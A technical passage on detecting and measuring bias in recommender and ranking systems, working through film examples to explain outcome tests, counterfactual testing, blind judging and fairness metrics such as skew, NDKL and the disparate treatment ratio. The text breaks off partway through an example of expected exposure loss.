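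*The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that high ratings are also concentrated on popular items in four data sets covering films, books, restaurants and other local businesses. In its MovieLens sample, about 20% of the films had around 65% of the ratings. An average over all of a group's ratings therefore mostly reflects its popular items. Good films may become popular, or popular films may attract more generous raters, and the study does not distinguish between these explanations.

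To find out how these high marks affect recommendations, Mansoury and colleagues changed the top marks of the most popular items to the lowest mark and retrained a recommender. Exposure became more even across items, but measured accuracy fell. They point out that this may not be a real loss, because the ratings used to test accuracy are concentrated on popular items too.

They then tried a gentler change, replacing each rating with its percentile among all the ratings for the same item. For example, if six out of nine people give a film five stars, a four becomes at most 30 out of 100. With one algorithm on MovieLens, this improved a measure of equal exposure by 76% and reduced accuracy by 7.6%. With some other algorithms and data sets, both measures improved. But percentiles remove much of the difference between well-liked and poorly liked films, so they would be a bad way to compare the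 ratings of two groups.

The study did not cover social groups, but the same testing problem applies to them. If a biased score has hidden a film, few people will have rated it, so the test will give a recommender little credit for suggesting it to people who would have liked it.

### Averages and the cut-off

Comparing group averages can also miss what happens at the selection cut-off. In the earlier list of 100 films chosen from 1,000 with a β of 0.9, both groups have an average true value of 0.5 over the whole catalogue, but the 74 selected men-led films average 0.926 and the 26 women-led ones 0.974. If viewers' ratings ran from one star for a true value of 0 to five stars for a true value of 1, these averages would be 4.71 and 4.89 stars. The gap would be less than a fifth of a star, even though men-led films took nearly three times as many places.

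When ratings are even across the catalogue, the groups are equally good on average, but this doesn't show which films the system selected. Ratings are even among the recommended films if viewers enjoyed the selected films from each group equally. In this example, the ratings are even across the catalogue but not among the recommended films.

Real rating data usually mix the two, because recommended films collect many ratings and the others collect a few. The table shows the average over all ratings in the example, assuming that every viewer rates a film at its true value:

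| Ratings per recommended film, for each rating of another film | Men-led | Women-led |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.743 | 0.652 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.897 |
| 1,000 | 0.923 | 0.965 |

The bias in selection is the same in every row. When recommended films get 10 times as many ratings as the rest, women-led films seem worse, because fewer of them are on the list and the weaker ones make up more of the group's ratings. At 1,000 times, they seem better. At 100 times, the two averages are almost identical, which an analyst could easily mistake for evidence of fair treatment.

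Averaging within each film first and then across films would give 0.5 for both groups in every row. This would better test whether the groups are equally good, but it would still not describe the list.

### Raters who mark a group down

Ratings can also contain the same prejudice as the scores. Suppose that 5% of raters give every women-led film the lowest mark, as in Mehrotra and Vishnoi's *Ghostbusters* example. A film that deserves an average of 4 then gets 4 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05 = 3.85. This drop is less than 4%, small enough that the ratings can still look even. About 8% of raters would have to do this before the gap for such a film reached 6%, the largest gap in the MovieLens data.

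The example is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured how many MovieLens users rate this way. But it raises a problem for Mehrotra and Vishnoi's use of ratings to judge their corrected lists. If raters penalise women-led films, those ratings are biased against the films that the lists are supposed to add.

Harsher ratings can cancel out the effect of stricter selection. In the list of 100, the women-led films deserve 4.89 stars and the men-led ones 4.71. If 5% of raters give the women-led films one star, those films' average falls to 4.70. The two groups then have nearly the same rating, although women-led films face bias in both the scores and the ratings.

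Prejudice in ratings can also be less deliberate. *Linguistic gender congruity differentially correlates with film and novel ratings* reports that Goodreads users gave higher ratings to women's novels written in more stereotypically feminine language, with no significant effect for men's novels. This is a correlation across about 150 novels, so differences in subject or readership could explain it. But if readers do reward women for writing as expected, a woman's war novel could get lower ratings for the same reason it gets a low relevance score.

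A film's average rating also depends on who rates it. Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, studied 1,259 MovieLens users who had rated at least 90 action films and romances, of whom 981 were men. By their figures, romances made up about 29% of the men's ratings in these two genres and about 51% of the women's. The average for an action film therefore mostly reflects men's opinions. If 90 men give a film three stars and ten women give it four, the women's higher ratings raise its average only to 3.1. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, warn of the same problem when researchers judge a recommender by its average performance over all users.

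### Author gender in book ratings

Ratings can also be even in number, with each group receiving a similar share. The best evidence on this comes from *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (Ekstrand and Kluver, 2021), which compared the share of women authors across available books, the books people rated and the books that common algorithms recommended.

In the preprint of the article, Ekstrand and Kluver report that women wrote 22.7% of the books in the Library of Congress catalogue whose author's gender was known. Their share was higher among books that people had rated or shelved online, and higher still when each book counted once for every user:

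| Source | Women's share of books | Women's share of ratings or other interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30.6% | 38.9% |
| BookCrossing | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| Goodreads | 37.7% | 48.2% |

On Goodreads, the two genders were nearly even. Women's books averaged about one and a half times as many interactions as men's, though a few very popular authors could account for the difference. Author gender was known for only about 35% of the books, and the researchers could not tell whether the missing data favoured one gender.

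This near-even total did not determine what the algorithms recommended. Ekstrand and Kluver had several algorithms recommend 50 books to each of 1,000 Goodreads users. Women had written about 45% of the books in the average user's history. Algorithms that used only whether someone had rated or shelved a book recommended 42% to 49% books by women. Two algorithms that also used the rating values recommended 36% and 40%.

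The study counted books and did not compare how highly people rated them, so it does not show that women's books got lower ratings. The two algorithms that used the ratings were also much less accurate than their counterparts, so their lists may reflect the algorithms' weaknesses more than readers' opinions.

The researchers also forced the lists to contain equal numbers of books by women and men. For the algorithms that ignored the marks, this reduced accuracy on Goodreads by about 2% to 7%, measured by how high the algorithm ranked a book the user had already chosen. Good books the user had never come across don't count toward this measure, so the loss in recommendation quality could be smaller.

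### What even ratings support

If few raters marked one group's films down, even ratings are good evidence that the people who chose films from each group enjoyed them about equally. This weakens one possible defence of a low relevance score, that the films disappoint the people who watch them.

The user ratings don't show whether the low scores were wrong, or how many other people would have enjoyed the films. For music, LaunchCast could investigate how many other people would enjoy a song by asking people to listen to random songs for 30 seconds. A film takes about two hours, so the same evidence is much harder to collect.

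## Testing whether a score gap is bias

If one group's items have lower relevance scores on average, either the scoring is biased or the items really are less relevant. The scores alone cannot show which. Suppose women-led war films average 0.42 for the tag "war" and men-led ones average 0.60. The catalogue would contain the same scores whether the women-led films deserve 0.60 and a bias factor of 0.7 lowers their scores, or they contain less war and deserve 0.42.

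Researchers need more data to tell whether a score gap is bias. Some tests need only the items and a way to rescore them. Others also need a record of which items the system selected and how well they did.

### Comparing items with the same content

The simplest test matches items on content. For the war films, researchers could measure how much of each film takes place in combat, pair every women-led film with a men-led one that has about as much, and average the differences in score within the pairs. If close matches are scarce, a regression can make the adjustment instead:

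score = a + b × (1 if women-led, otherwise 0) + c × (share of the film in combat)

The coefficient b is the score gap that remains between women-led films and other films with the same amount of combat. A negative b suggests bias against women-led films, but only if the researchers adjusted for the right content.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, describe two mistakes in choosing what to control for. One is leaving out a relevant variable. If loan officers consider payment history, and it differs by race but is missing from the data, a regression can suggest discrimination where there is none. Matching action films only on their genre label would have the same flaw if the women-led ones were more often part romance.

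The opposite mistake is to adjust for something that is part of the bias. Jung and colleagues give the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, a rule that excluded most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that compared only employees with the same schooling would have shown a smaller racial gap, or none, because the diploma rule produced the gap.

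This mistake is easy to make with relevance scores because the most convenient content features are often the inputs to the score. Suppose two films contain equal amounts of war, but 50% of the men-led film's reviews mention "war" and 30% of the women-led film's do. If the score is this share, the films get 0.5 and 0.3. Researchers who match on mentions of "war" will pair the women-led film with a men-led film that also has 30%, but that film probably contains less war than the women-led one. Both score 0.3, so the comparison doesn't show the bias. A feature that reviewers cannot influence, such as minutes of combat timed by someone watching the film, would be safer, though it takes far more work to measure.

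Jung and colleagues propose a compromise called risk-adjusted regression. It first predicts the outcome that the decision is supposed to depend on, using everything known about each case, including group membership. It then compares how often the groups are selected at the same predicted outcome, and calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the gap. For films, the outcome could be whether a viewer enjoys a recommended film. Mentions of "war" would then count only as far as they help predict enjoyment.

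The choice of method can change the measured gap a lot. Jung and colleagues analysed 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. An ordinary regression that adjusted for all the recorded variables gave substantially smaller gaps, so the usual adjustments had hidden part of the disparity. Jung and colleagues' method needs reliable outcomes for both groups, which a catalogue of scores does not contain.

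### Changing only the group cue

Researchers can make two similar items instead of looking for them. They change the words that indicate an item's group and score it again, so any difference in score comes from the changed words. Wang and colleagues did this with advertisers' names, and Vohra and Ravikiran did it with job applicants' names.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full procedure for testing software that ranks job candidates for bias. Language models write a neutral CV, then versions that each add one cue about gender, age, place of residence, language or disability. The ranking system compares every version with a job description. The CVs include both suitable and unsuitable candidates, because a biased system might wrongly promote some people as well as demote others.

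Since every altered CV has an original, the statistics can use the pairs:

- The score change is the altered version's score minus the original's. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether increases and decreases balance out, taking their size into account.
- The mean absolute rank change is the average number of places that candidates move, in either direction.
- The flip rate is the share of candidates who cross the cut-off for the shortlist. McNemar's test checks whether as many enter as drop out.

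Suppose researchers replace male words with female ones in 200 film descriptions, and 24 films drop below the cut-off while 6 rise above it. If the words made no difference to a film's chances, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 tries. This is strong evidence of bias, even if the average score has hardly changed. Researchers could not detect this bias from the mean absolute rank change, because it is the same whether all the altered films fall by three places or half fall and half rise by three places.

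Yashwant and colleagues tried the procedure on 100 candidates, five jobs and nine kinds of cue. The changes in score stayed within their tolerance for every cue. Rank stability and a measure of ranking quality gave a few borderline results, one of them for the neutral CVs, to which no cue had been added. An audit needs an unaltered comparison like this because borderline results can appear without any cue.

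The main danger is that the new wording changes more than the group the CV signals. A language model asked to turn a man's CV into a woman's might also make it less assertive, and the weaker writing could then affect the ranking system's score. Yashwant and colleagues therefore write the qualifications first and instruct the model to preserve them when it adds the cue. They also recommend that the model writing the CVs come from a different family from any model that scores them, in case models give higher scores to text in their own style.

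Films are harder to alter than CVs because the lead's gender can affect much of a film's plot, while a name is only a small part of a CV. If researchers changed a platoon of men to women, the film would also become more unusual, and that might affect the score a model gives it.

A system can pass this test and still be biased. If it scores films about army nurses too low for "war", changing "she" to "he" will have little effect, because the story is still about nurses. If scores depend on reviews, tags or clicks, changing a film's description won't change those inputs. To test the tag genome, researchers would have to change the gendered words in the reviews and recompute the scores.

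### Judging again with the group hidden

When people supply the scores, researchers can ask others to judge the same items without knowing the group. The statistic is a difference between two differences:

effect of the cue = (open − hidden score, women-led films) − (open − hidden score, men-led films)

Suppose women-led films average 0.40 when judges know who leads them and 0.48 when they do not, while men-led films average 0.55 and 0.56. Knowing who leads a film lowers the average score by 0.08 for women-led films and 0.01 for men-led films, so it accounts for 0.07 of the original 0.15 gap. The other 0.08 remains when judges do not know who leads the films, and could reflect the films' content.

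Researchers have often used this method to look for bias in school marks, comparing teachers' marks for their own pupils with anonymous marks. *The Extent of Bias in Grading* (Andersland, 2017) examines when the comparison is valid. Most studies compare marks for two different pieces of work, such as classwork and a national exam. In Norwegian data of this kind, the gap between teachers' marks and anonymous marks differed significantly between boys and girls. Bias might not be the cause, because girls might do better in classwork than in exams, or classwork might test a skill that the exam does not. But in an experiment in Bergen, where a second teacher anonymously marked the same test as the pupils' own teacher, a similar difference was not statistically significant.

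Comparing two marks for the same work can still give a misleading result. Andersland found that teachers' marks and anonymous marks were related to ability in different ways. Suppose judges who know the film are more cautious and move every score a fifth of the way towards 0.5. A group that averages 0.7 under hidden judging will then average 0.66, and a group that averages 0.3 will average 0.34. The formula gives an effect of 0.08 in favour of the second group, although the judges applied the same rule to both. Comparing films with similar scores under hidden judging would reduce this problem.

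Another test is to show the cue for some judgements and hide it for others, at random. In the best-known experiment of this kind on academic papers, according to *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017), the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to reviewers who either could or could not see the authors' names. Authors at mid-ranking institutions did better when their names were visible. Women did slightly better when names were hidden, but the difference was not statistically significant.

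In a later experiment at WSDM, a computer science conference, reviewers who could see the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors, by a factor of 1.76 according to *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017). However, *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that the statistical test used in that experiment can indicate bias when there is none. One cause is imprecise measurement of quality. If famous authors write better papers on average, and the measure of quality misses some of the difference, fame will help predict votes even if reviewers ignore the names. The paper also offers tests that need fewer assumptions and control the rate of false alarms.

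The cue also has to stay hidden. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* found that 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess at an author. Hiding a film's lead would be harder, since anyone who has seen the film knows who the lead is. Judges could read a plot summary without names or pronouns, but they would know less about the film than the original judges did.

### Selection rates and outcomes

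The benchmark test compares how often the recommender selects items from each group. If it recommends 6% of men-led films and 3% of women-led ones, the gap might be due to bias, or the men-led films might suit the users better.

Whether a group's share looks low depends on which items researchers consider eligible. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) calls this the denominator problem. Suppose women lead 8% of the films in a list of war films. That is low compared with the MovieLens study, where 23% of films were not led by men, but it could be high compared with the share of all war films that women lead.

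The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing success rates instead. If a bank lends to minority applicants only when they are exceptionally reliable, those who receive loans should repay more often than white borrowers. The equivalent sign of bias in a recommender is that users like one group's selected items more than the other's. This outcome test gives the right answer for the earlier list of 100 films with a β of 0.9, where the selected women-led films are better on average than the selected men-led ones.

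The averages can differ even if the cut-off is the same, because they include items well above it, where the decision was easy. Economists call this inframarginality. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 1% chance. For Black drivers, the chances are 50% and 1%. Police search everyone with at least a 10% chance, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time, so someone using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that police search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

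The error can also go the other way. The following table uses two examples from Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, and shows the number of selected candidates at each level of true quality:

| Case | Group | Quality 0.6 | Quality 0.8 | Quality 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off | O | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Same cut-off | X | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.78 |
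| Group X scored 0.2 too low | O | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Group X scored 0.2 too low | X | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.90 |

In the fair case, the averages differ only because more of group X's candidates are well above the cut-off. In the biased case, the averages are identical even though a candidate from group X needs a quality of 0.8 to be selected and one from group O needs 0.6. Recommended films from two groups can therefore have equal average ratings when one group faces a higher cut-off.

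### Looking close to the cut-off

The natural remedy is to compare only the items that were barely selected. In the biased case, the weakest selected candidate has a quality of 0.6 in group O and 0.8 in group X, which shows that group X had to meet a higher standard. In practice, few items score exactly at the cut-off, so researchers also have to include some that score slightly above it. If they include too few, the result depends mostly on chance, but if they include too many, inframarginality distorts the comparison again.

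Yu and Saint-Jacques used this approach to audit old versions of two LinkedIn algorithms while they worked at the company. The first, InstaJobs, predicts how well a new job suits a member and sends the member a notification if the score is high enough. A notification counts as 0 if the member does not apply, 1 if the member applies and the recruiter pays attention to the application, and an undisclosed value in between if the member applies but the recruiter does not pay attention.

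Yu and Saint-Jacques divided the notifications into tenths by score and adjusted for differences in score within each tenth. Men had better outcomes than women with similar scores, including in the tenth just above the cut-off. The algorithm therefore underestimated men relative to women, by its own measure of success. They then simulated a correction that kept the number of notifications per job the same. Men and members of unknown gender received more notifications, while women received fewer, and the predicted total outcome rose by almost 1%. The gain was small because the correction changed only borderline notifications, which were the least likely to succeed.

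The other algorithm, People You May Know, ranks members whom a user might want to connect with. Here every place in the list is worth something different, so there is no single cut-off. The test has to compare men and women at every level of score:

average outcome of women with score s = average outcome of men with score s

In this case, women had better outcomes than men with similar scores, so the algorithm was underestimating women. Two algorithms at the same company had errors in opposite directions, so auditing one would have been a poor way to predict the other's error. LinkedIn did not publish the size of either gap.

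Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test, which uses a statistical model to estimate each group's cut-off and its spread of true probabilities together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and concluded that inframarginality had made the ordinary outcome test misleading there. But different combinations of cut-off and spread can produce the same data, so the test's results depend partly on the model's assumptions.

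### Neighbours in a ranked list

Outsiders can often see the order of a system's results but rarely its scores. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) presents a test that requires only the order, each item's group and each item's outcome.

They call a ranking unbiased if it puts the items expected to do best at the top, regardless of group. In such a ranking, the higher of two neighbours must do at least as well on average, whichever group is above:

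average of (outcome at rank r − outcome at rank r + 1) ≥ 0

In an unbiased system, a film has to do at least as well on average as the film ranked just below it. This has to hold separately for lists with a men-led film above a women-led film and for lists with the opposite order. Suppose that whenever a men-led film is third and a women-led film is fourth, the women-led film does better on average. Since a higher place is worth more, the system could get a better result by swapping the two in all such lists, and an unbiased system would already have done so.

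Comparing neighbouring items is enough, because if the first item does at least as well as the second, and the second at least as well as the third, then the first does at least as well as the third. Roth and colleagues also prove that nothing more can be learned from these data, because if every inequality holds, some unbiased system could have produced the lists.

A list of 30 items from two groups has about a billion possible patterns of groups, too many to check in practice. Roth and colleagues therefore consider only the groups of the two neighbouring items and ignore the rest of the list. They test each pair of ranks separately, then run a joint test so that they do not mistake one chance result among many for evidence.

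A higher place can itself improve an item's outcome, since more people look at it. If a higher place raises clicks by a factor of 1 + γ, the test has to increase the lower item's clicks by the same factor:

average of (outcome at rank r − (1 + γ) × outcome at rank r + 1) ≥ 0

Suppose the men-led film in third place gets 40 clicks per 1,000 viewers and the women-led film in fourth place gets 38. If moving from fourth to third place adds 10% to a film's clicks, the women-led film would have had 41.8 in third place, so the order is wrong. If the move adds only 3%, it would have had 39.1, so the order is right. The result can therefore depend on a precise estimate of γ, which Roth and colleagues suggest getting from an experiment that shuffles the order.

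They tried the test on InstaJobs, using about 193,000 jobs. InstaJobs does not produce ranked lists, so they made some by ordering the top 11 notified candidates for each job by score. This let them check the test against the scores themselves. Position in the list also could not affect the results, because no recruiter or member ever saw the lists.

When a woman ranked just above a man, the man had the better average outcome at all ten pairs of ranks. Eight of these differences were statistically significant, and so was the joint test (p < 0.01). When a man ranked just above a woman, the man again did better, as expected from his higher rank. Men also had better outcomes than women with the same score, which confirms the result. This is good evidence that the test works, but it is not a separate case of bias, because Yu and Saint-Jacques's audit covered the same algorithm.

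The test can miss a small bias. In an unbiased list, the higher of two neighbours is usually slightly better, and a bias smaller than this difference will not change which one is better on average. If ten films have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours differ by about 0.09 on average. With a penalty of 0.02 for women-led films, the higher film would still be better on average in every kind of pair. With 1,000 candidates, neighbours differ by about 0.001, and the same penalty would be easy to detect with enough lists. The test therefore suits large catalogues, where small errors also do the most damage.

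### Combining selection rates and outcomes

The benchmark and outcome tests fail for different reasons, but they can still agree and both be wrong. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Red drivers are searched more often and with less success, so both tests indicate that police need less evidence to search them. That is correct if the cut-offs are a 30% chance of contraband for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. But the same four percentages can arise if the cut-offs are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would mean police need more evidence to search red drivers.

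Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, proved that agreement is reliable under one main assumption. Let R be the probability of success, given everything the decision-maker knows about a case. The assumption is that

P(case belongs to group 1 | R = r)

only rises or only falls as r increases. For films, this means that as one moves from the least to the most promising, the women-led share must not rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It may stay level. The theorem in its basic form also requires that each group has some cases at every level of R and that the decision-maker selects everything above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. If group 1 then has a lower selection rate, though not zero, and a higher success rate among its selected cases, its cut-off must be higher.

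If the system selects women-led films at a lower rate than men-led films, but the selected ones succeed at a higher rate, then women-led films face a higher cut-off. Without a higher cut-off, at least one of these two findings would not occur. If women-led films were the more promising group, the system would select them at least as often as men-led films. If they were the less promising group, the selected ones would succeed no more often than the selected men-led films.

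The theorem also covers a system that applies one cut-off to biased scores, since the true cut-offs then differ. In the list of 100 films with a β of 0.9, the system selects 14.8% of men-led films and 5.2% of women-led films, and the selected women-led films have higher true values on average. Both tests correctly indicate bias against women-led films. A more general version of the theorem allows outcomes on a scale, such as star ratings. However, the test cannot be used when a system excludes every member of a group, because that group then has no outcomes to compare. This happens in the list of 50 films, where the same bias excludes every women-led film.

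The assumption can fail if it is much easier to tell good cases from bad ones in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint gives an example in which a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of the red group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the blue group, of whom 67% repay. Under the combined test, the bank would wrongly appear to hold the blue group to a higher standard. It uses the same cutoff for both groups, but the blue group's repayment probabilities are more spread out. A recommender could have a similar problem if it had many reviews and clicks for one group's items and few for the other's.

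Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption with data on loans, bail decisions, police searches and law school admissions. It held approximately in all four, and in simulations based on these data the combined test nearly always identified the right group when it was conclusive. They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, where it indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 of 56 police agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated discrimination against white people, compared with Black people, in about a third of the agencies, which conflicts with most other research.

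The tradeoff for this reliability is that the test often gives no answer. A group that is much stronger on average will tend to have both the higher selection rate and the higher success rate, even if it faces a somewhat higher cut-off. The test also does not measure how large the bias is.

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) applied the combined test to peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its rejected papers as well as the accepted ones. The study covered 10,416 papers with review scores near the cut-off, where a senior reviewer makes the decision. Papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than other papers with the same scores. If these papers had faced a higher bar, they should also have turned out better. The study compared citations, novelty and other outcomes, and checked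 whether the rejected papers later appeared in better venues. In 27 tests covering institution, country and gender, no significant difference pointed to a higher bar.

This does not prove that the decisions were fair. Reviewing at ICLR is anonymous, but authors may post their papers online beforehand. Among papers posted beforehand, those without a top-25 author had an acceptance rate 3.4 points lower than those with one, while the gap among the other papers was 0.2 points. The senior reviewers may have used the authors' institutions as a clue to quality. If that clue was accurate on average, the borderline papers from both groups would be equally good, and an outcome test would find no difference between them.

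A recommender can use group membership in the same way. If women-led films contained less war on average, a system could lower the "war" scores of all women-led films by the average difference and pass the test. A women-led film with as many battles as other films would still get too low a score.

### Outcomes with the same bias

All outcome tests assume that the outcome is a fair measure of what the system is supposed to find. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy show in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that the tests' validity depends on how closely decisions are tied to the outcome. Star ratings are a poor outcome for testing "war" scores because those scores are not meant to predict enjoyment. A better outcome would be whether people who wanted a war film say they got one.

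An outcome can match what a score is meant to predict and still be biased. In the earlier example, a model trained on biased clicks scored two equally relevant films 0.10 and 0.08. An auditor who also used clicks as the outcome would find both scores exactly right. If another model gave both films the correct score of 0.10, the auditor would conclude that it was biased against the first film.

The InstaJobs result is open to the same doubt, because the outcome it uses depends on whether members apply and whether recruiters respond. Yu and Saint-Jacques acknowledge that women may hold back from applying for jobs they are qualified for, and that recruiters may be biased. Either would lower women's outcomes and make the algorithm seem to underestimate men. The audit shows that the scores predicted people's behavior incorrectly, but not that the men were better suited to the jobs.

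Yu and Saint-Jacques exclude such human bias from their definition of algorithmic bias because it needs different remedies. Correcting a score will not make recruiters fairer, but showing names and photographs less prominently might. This is a sensible way to decide what engineers should fix, but it makes little difference to the candidate or film-maker who loses a place whether the error began with the algorithm or with the people it learned from.

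To detect that kind of error, an auditor needs an outcome that the bias has not affected. Ratings from people who have watched a film are better than clicks because the poster matters less by then, but some raters may still mark a group down. Judgements made by people who can't see the group avoid this problem, though someone has to collect them specially.

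## Measuring the gap in the list, and why fairness metrics can miss it

Researchers can measure how unevenly a system's list treats two groups. Simple measures count the items from each group, and more elaborate ones also account for position or relevance. Measures that use relevance can make a biased list look fair if the relevance scores are biased too, even though these measures sound the fairest.

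### Shares of the list

With a bias factor of 0.9, the earlier list of 100 films had 74 led by men and 26 led by women, from a catalogue with 500 of each. The selection rates are 14.8% for men-led films and 5.2% for women-led films, a ratio of 0.35. Equal treatment would give a ratio of 1, and the 80% rule requires at least 0.8.

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, introduced a measure for LinkedIn that compares a group's share of the first k places with the share it ought to have:

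Skew@k = ln(share of the top k / desired share)

If the desired share is half, the skew is ln(0.26 / 0.50) = −0.65 for women-led films and ln(0.74 / 0.50) = 0.39 for men-led ones. The ideal skew is zero, when a group has exactly its desired share. Because of the logarithm, double the desired share and half of it give skews of equal size, 0.69 and −0.69. An example in the LinkedIn paper gives −0.3 for a halved share because it uses the base-10 logarithm. MinSkew@k is the lowest skew of any group.

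*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) leaves out the logarithm and divides the lowest group's figure by the highest group's. With two groups, this is again the selection-rate ratio, 0.52 / 1.48 = 0.35. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* (2022) points out that with more groups, measures of this kind depend only on the best- and worst-treated ones.

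The skew depends on which desired share is chosen. LinkedIn uses the gender split among people who match the search, not among all its members. If women led only 30% of the films that fit a request, the skew of the same list would be ln(0.26 / 0.30), or just −0.14.

The length of the list matters even more. These are the results for different lengths of the same ranking:

| Places (k) | Women-led films | Selection-rate ratio | Skew@k |
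|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 75 | 13 | 0.21 | −1.06 |
| 100 | 26 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| 500 | 237 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

The bias factor is 0.9 in every row, so an auditor can't determine from either measure how biased the scores are without further assumptions. At 50 places the skew has no finite value, because zero has no logarithm.

Chance also has a large effect on short lists. If a system picks ten films at random from a large catalogue with equal groups, the average MinSkew@10 is about −0.32, even excluding the one list in 500 that has no films from one of the groups. For random lists of 100, the average is about −0.09. MinSkew can't rise above zero, so chance imbalances in opposite directions don't cancel out in the average. An auditor who averages MinSkew over many short lists should therefore compare the result with the average for random lists of the same length, not with zero.

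### Positions in the list

Counting films ignores their order. In the example, the system sorts by observed score, and no women-led film scores above 0.9. Men-led films therefore fill the first 50 places, and the 26 women-led films are scattered over places 51 to 100.

With the usual weight of 1/log₂(rank + 1), women-led films get 20% of the exposure. The exposure ratio, which compares the average exposure of all films in each group, is 0.25. The same 26 films would get 40% of the exposure if they were all at the top of the list, and 19% if they were all at the bottom.

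These figures depend on the weight assumed for each place in the list. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) notes that people eventually abandon a long list, but the usual formula still gives the 100th place 15% of the weight of the first. If nobody looked past the 50th film, the women-led films would have no exposure.

*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) compares eleven measures, including attention-weighted rank fairness. This measure takes each group's share of exposure, here 80% and 20%, and converts the distance between these shares and the desired ones into a score with a maximum of 1.

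Normalized discounted KL divergence (NDKL), which LinkedIn also uses, repeats the comparison for the top 1, the top 2 and so on down the list:

NDKL = Σ [weight of rank i × divergence of the top i] / Σ (weight of rank i)

The divergence is the average of the groups' skews, weighted by their shares of the top i. It is zero when those shares equal the desired shares.

| Measure | Example list | Only men-led films | Ideal |
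|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| Skew@100 | −0.65 | −∞ | 0 |
| Exposure ratio | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention-weighted rank fairness | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1 |
| NDKL | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0 |

With two equal groups and natural logarithms, even a list with no women-led films scores 0.78 out of 1, so a score of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds. Readers need to know the worst possible value to interpret such a score.

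NDKL can't show which group is worse off, because it would still be 0.53 if the men-led and women-led films swapped places. It also can't reach its ideal value here, because the first place always belongs to one group. Even a list that strictly alternates scores 0.04 with 100 places and 0.16 with ten.

Schumacher and colleagues put all the items from one group above all those from the other, then varied the length of the list and the size of the groups. The results of all ten measures they tested changed, even though the ordering was always as unequal as possible. Comparing a list of 20 westerns with a list of 200 dramas by any of these measures could therefore be misleading.

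### Exposure in proportion to relevance

The measures so far don't consider whether the films deserved their places. Merit-based measures do, by comparing exposure with relevance. The best known is the disparate treatment ratio (DTR):

DTR = (exposure of women-led films / their relevance) ÷ (exposure of men-led films / their relevance)

Exposure and relevance are averages over all the films in each group, and a DTR of 1 is ideal. In the example, both groups have an average true value of 0.5, so the DTR is 0.25, the same as the exposure ratio. But the platform has only its scores, which average 0.45 for women-led films, so it would calculate a DTR of 0.25 / 0.9 = 0.28.

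In general, a bias factor of β makes the measured DTR too high by a factor of 1/β:

| Exposure ratio | DTR by true values | DTR by biased scores (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

A list that gives women-led films 10% less exposure than they deserve gets a perfect DTR of 1, and a list that treats the groups equally appears unfair to men-led films. DTR is still useful for detecting the original problem, because the cut-off has turned a 10% error in the scores into a 75% loss of exposure. It is less useful as a target, because a company that adjusted its lists until the measured DTR was 1 would stop too early. With a β of 0.6, women-led films would get 60% of the exposure they should have.

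DTR also doesn't measure which films within a group get the exposure. Schumacher and colleagues show that it stays the same when two films from one group trade places, even if one is much more relevant. A list could therefore pass while showing a group's least relevant films.

Expected exposure loss (EEL) can fail more completely. It suits systems that vary the order of results between visits. The target is equal average exposure for equally relevant items, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between each item's exposure and its target.

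Suppose the system counts the 100 films with the highest observed scores as relevant and shuffles them for each visitor:

1. The biased scores mark 74 men-led and 26 women-led films as relevant.
2. The target for each of these films is a hundredth of the total exposure, or about 0.21. The target for every other film is zero.
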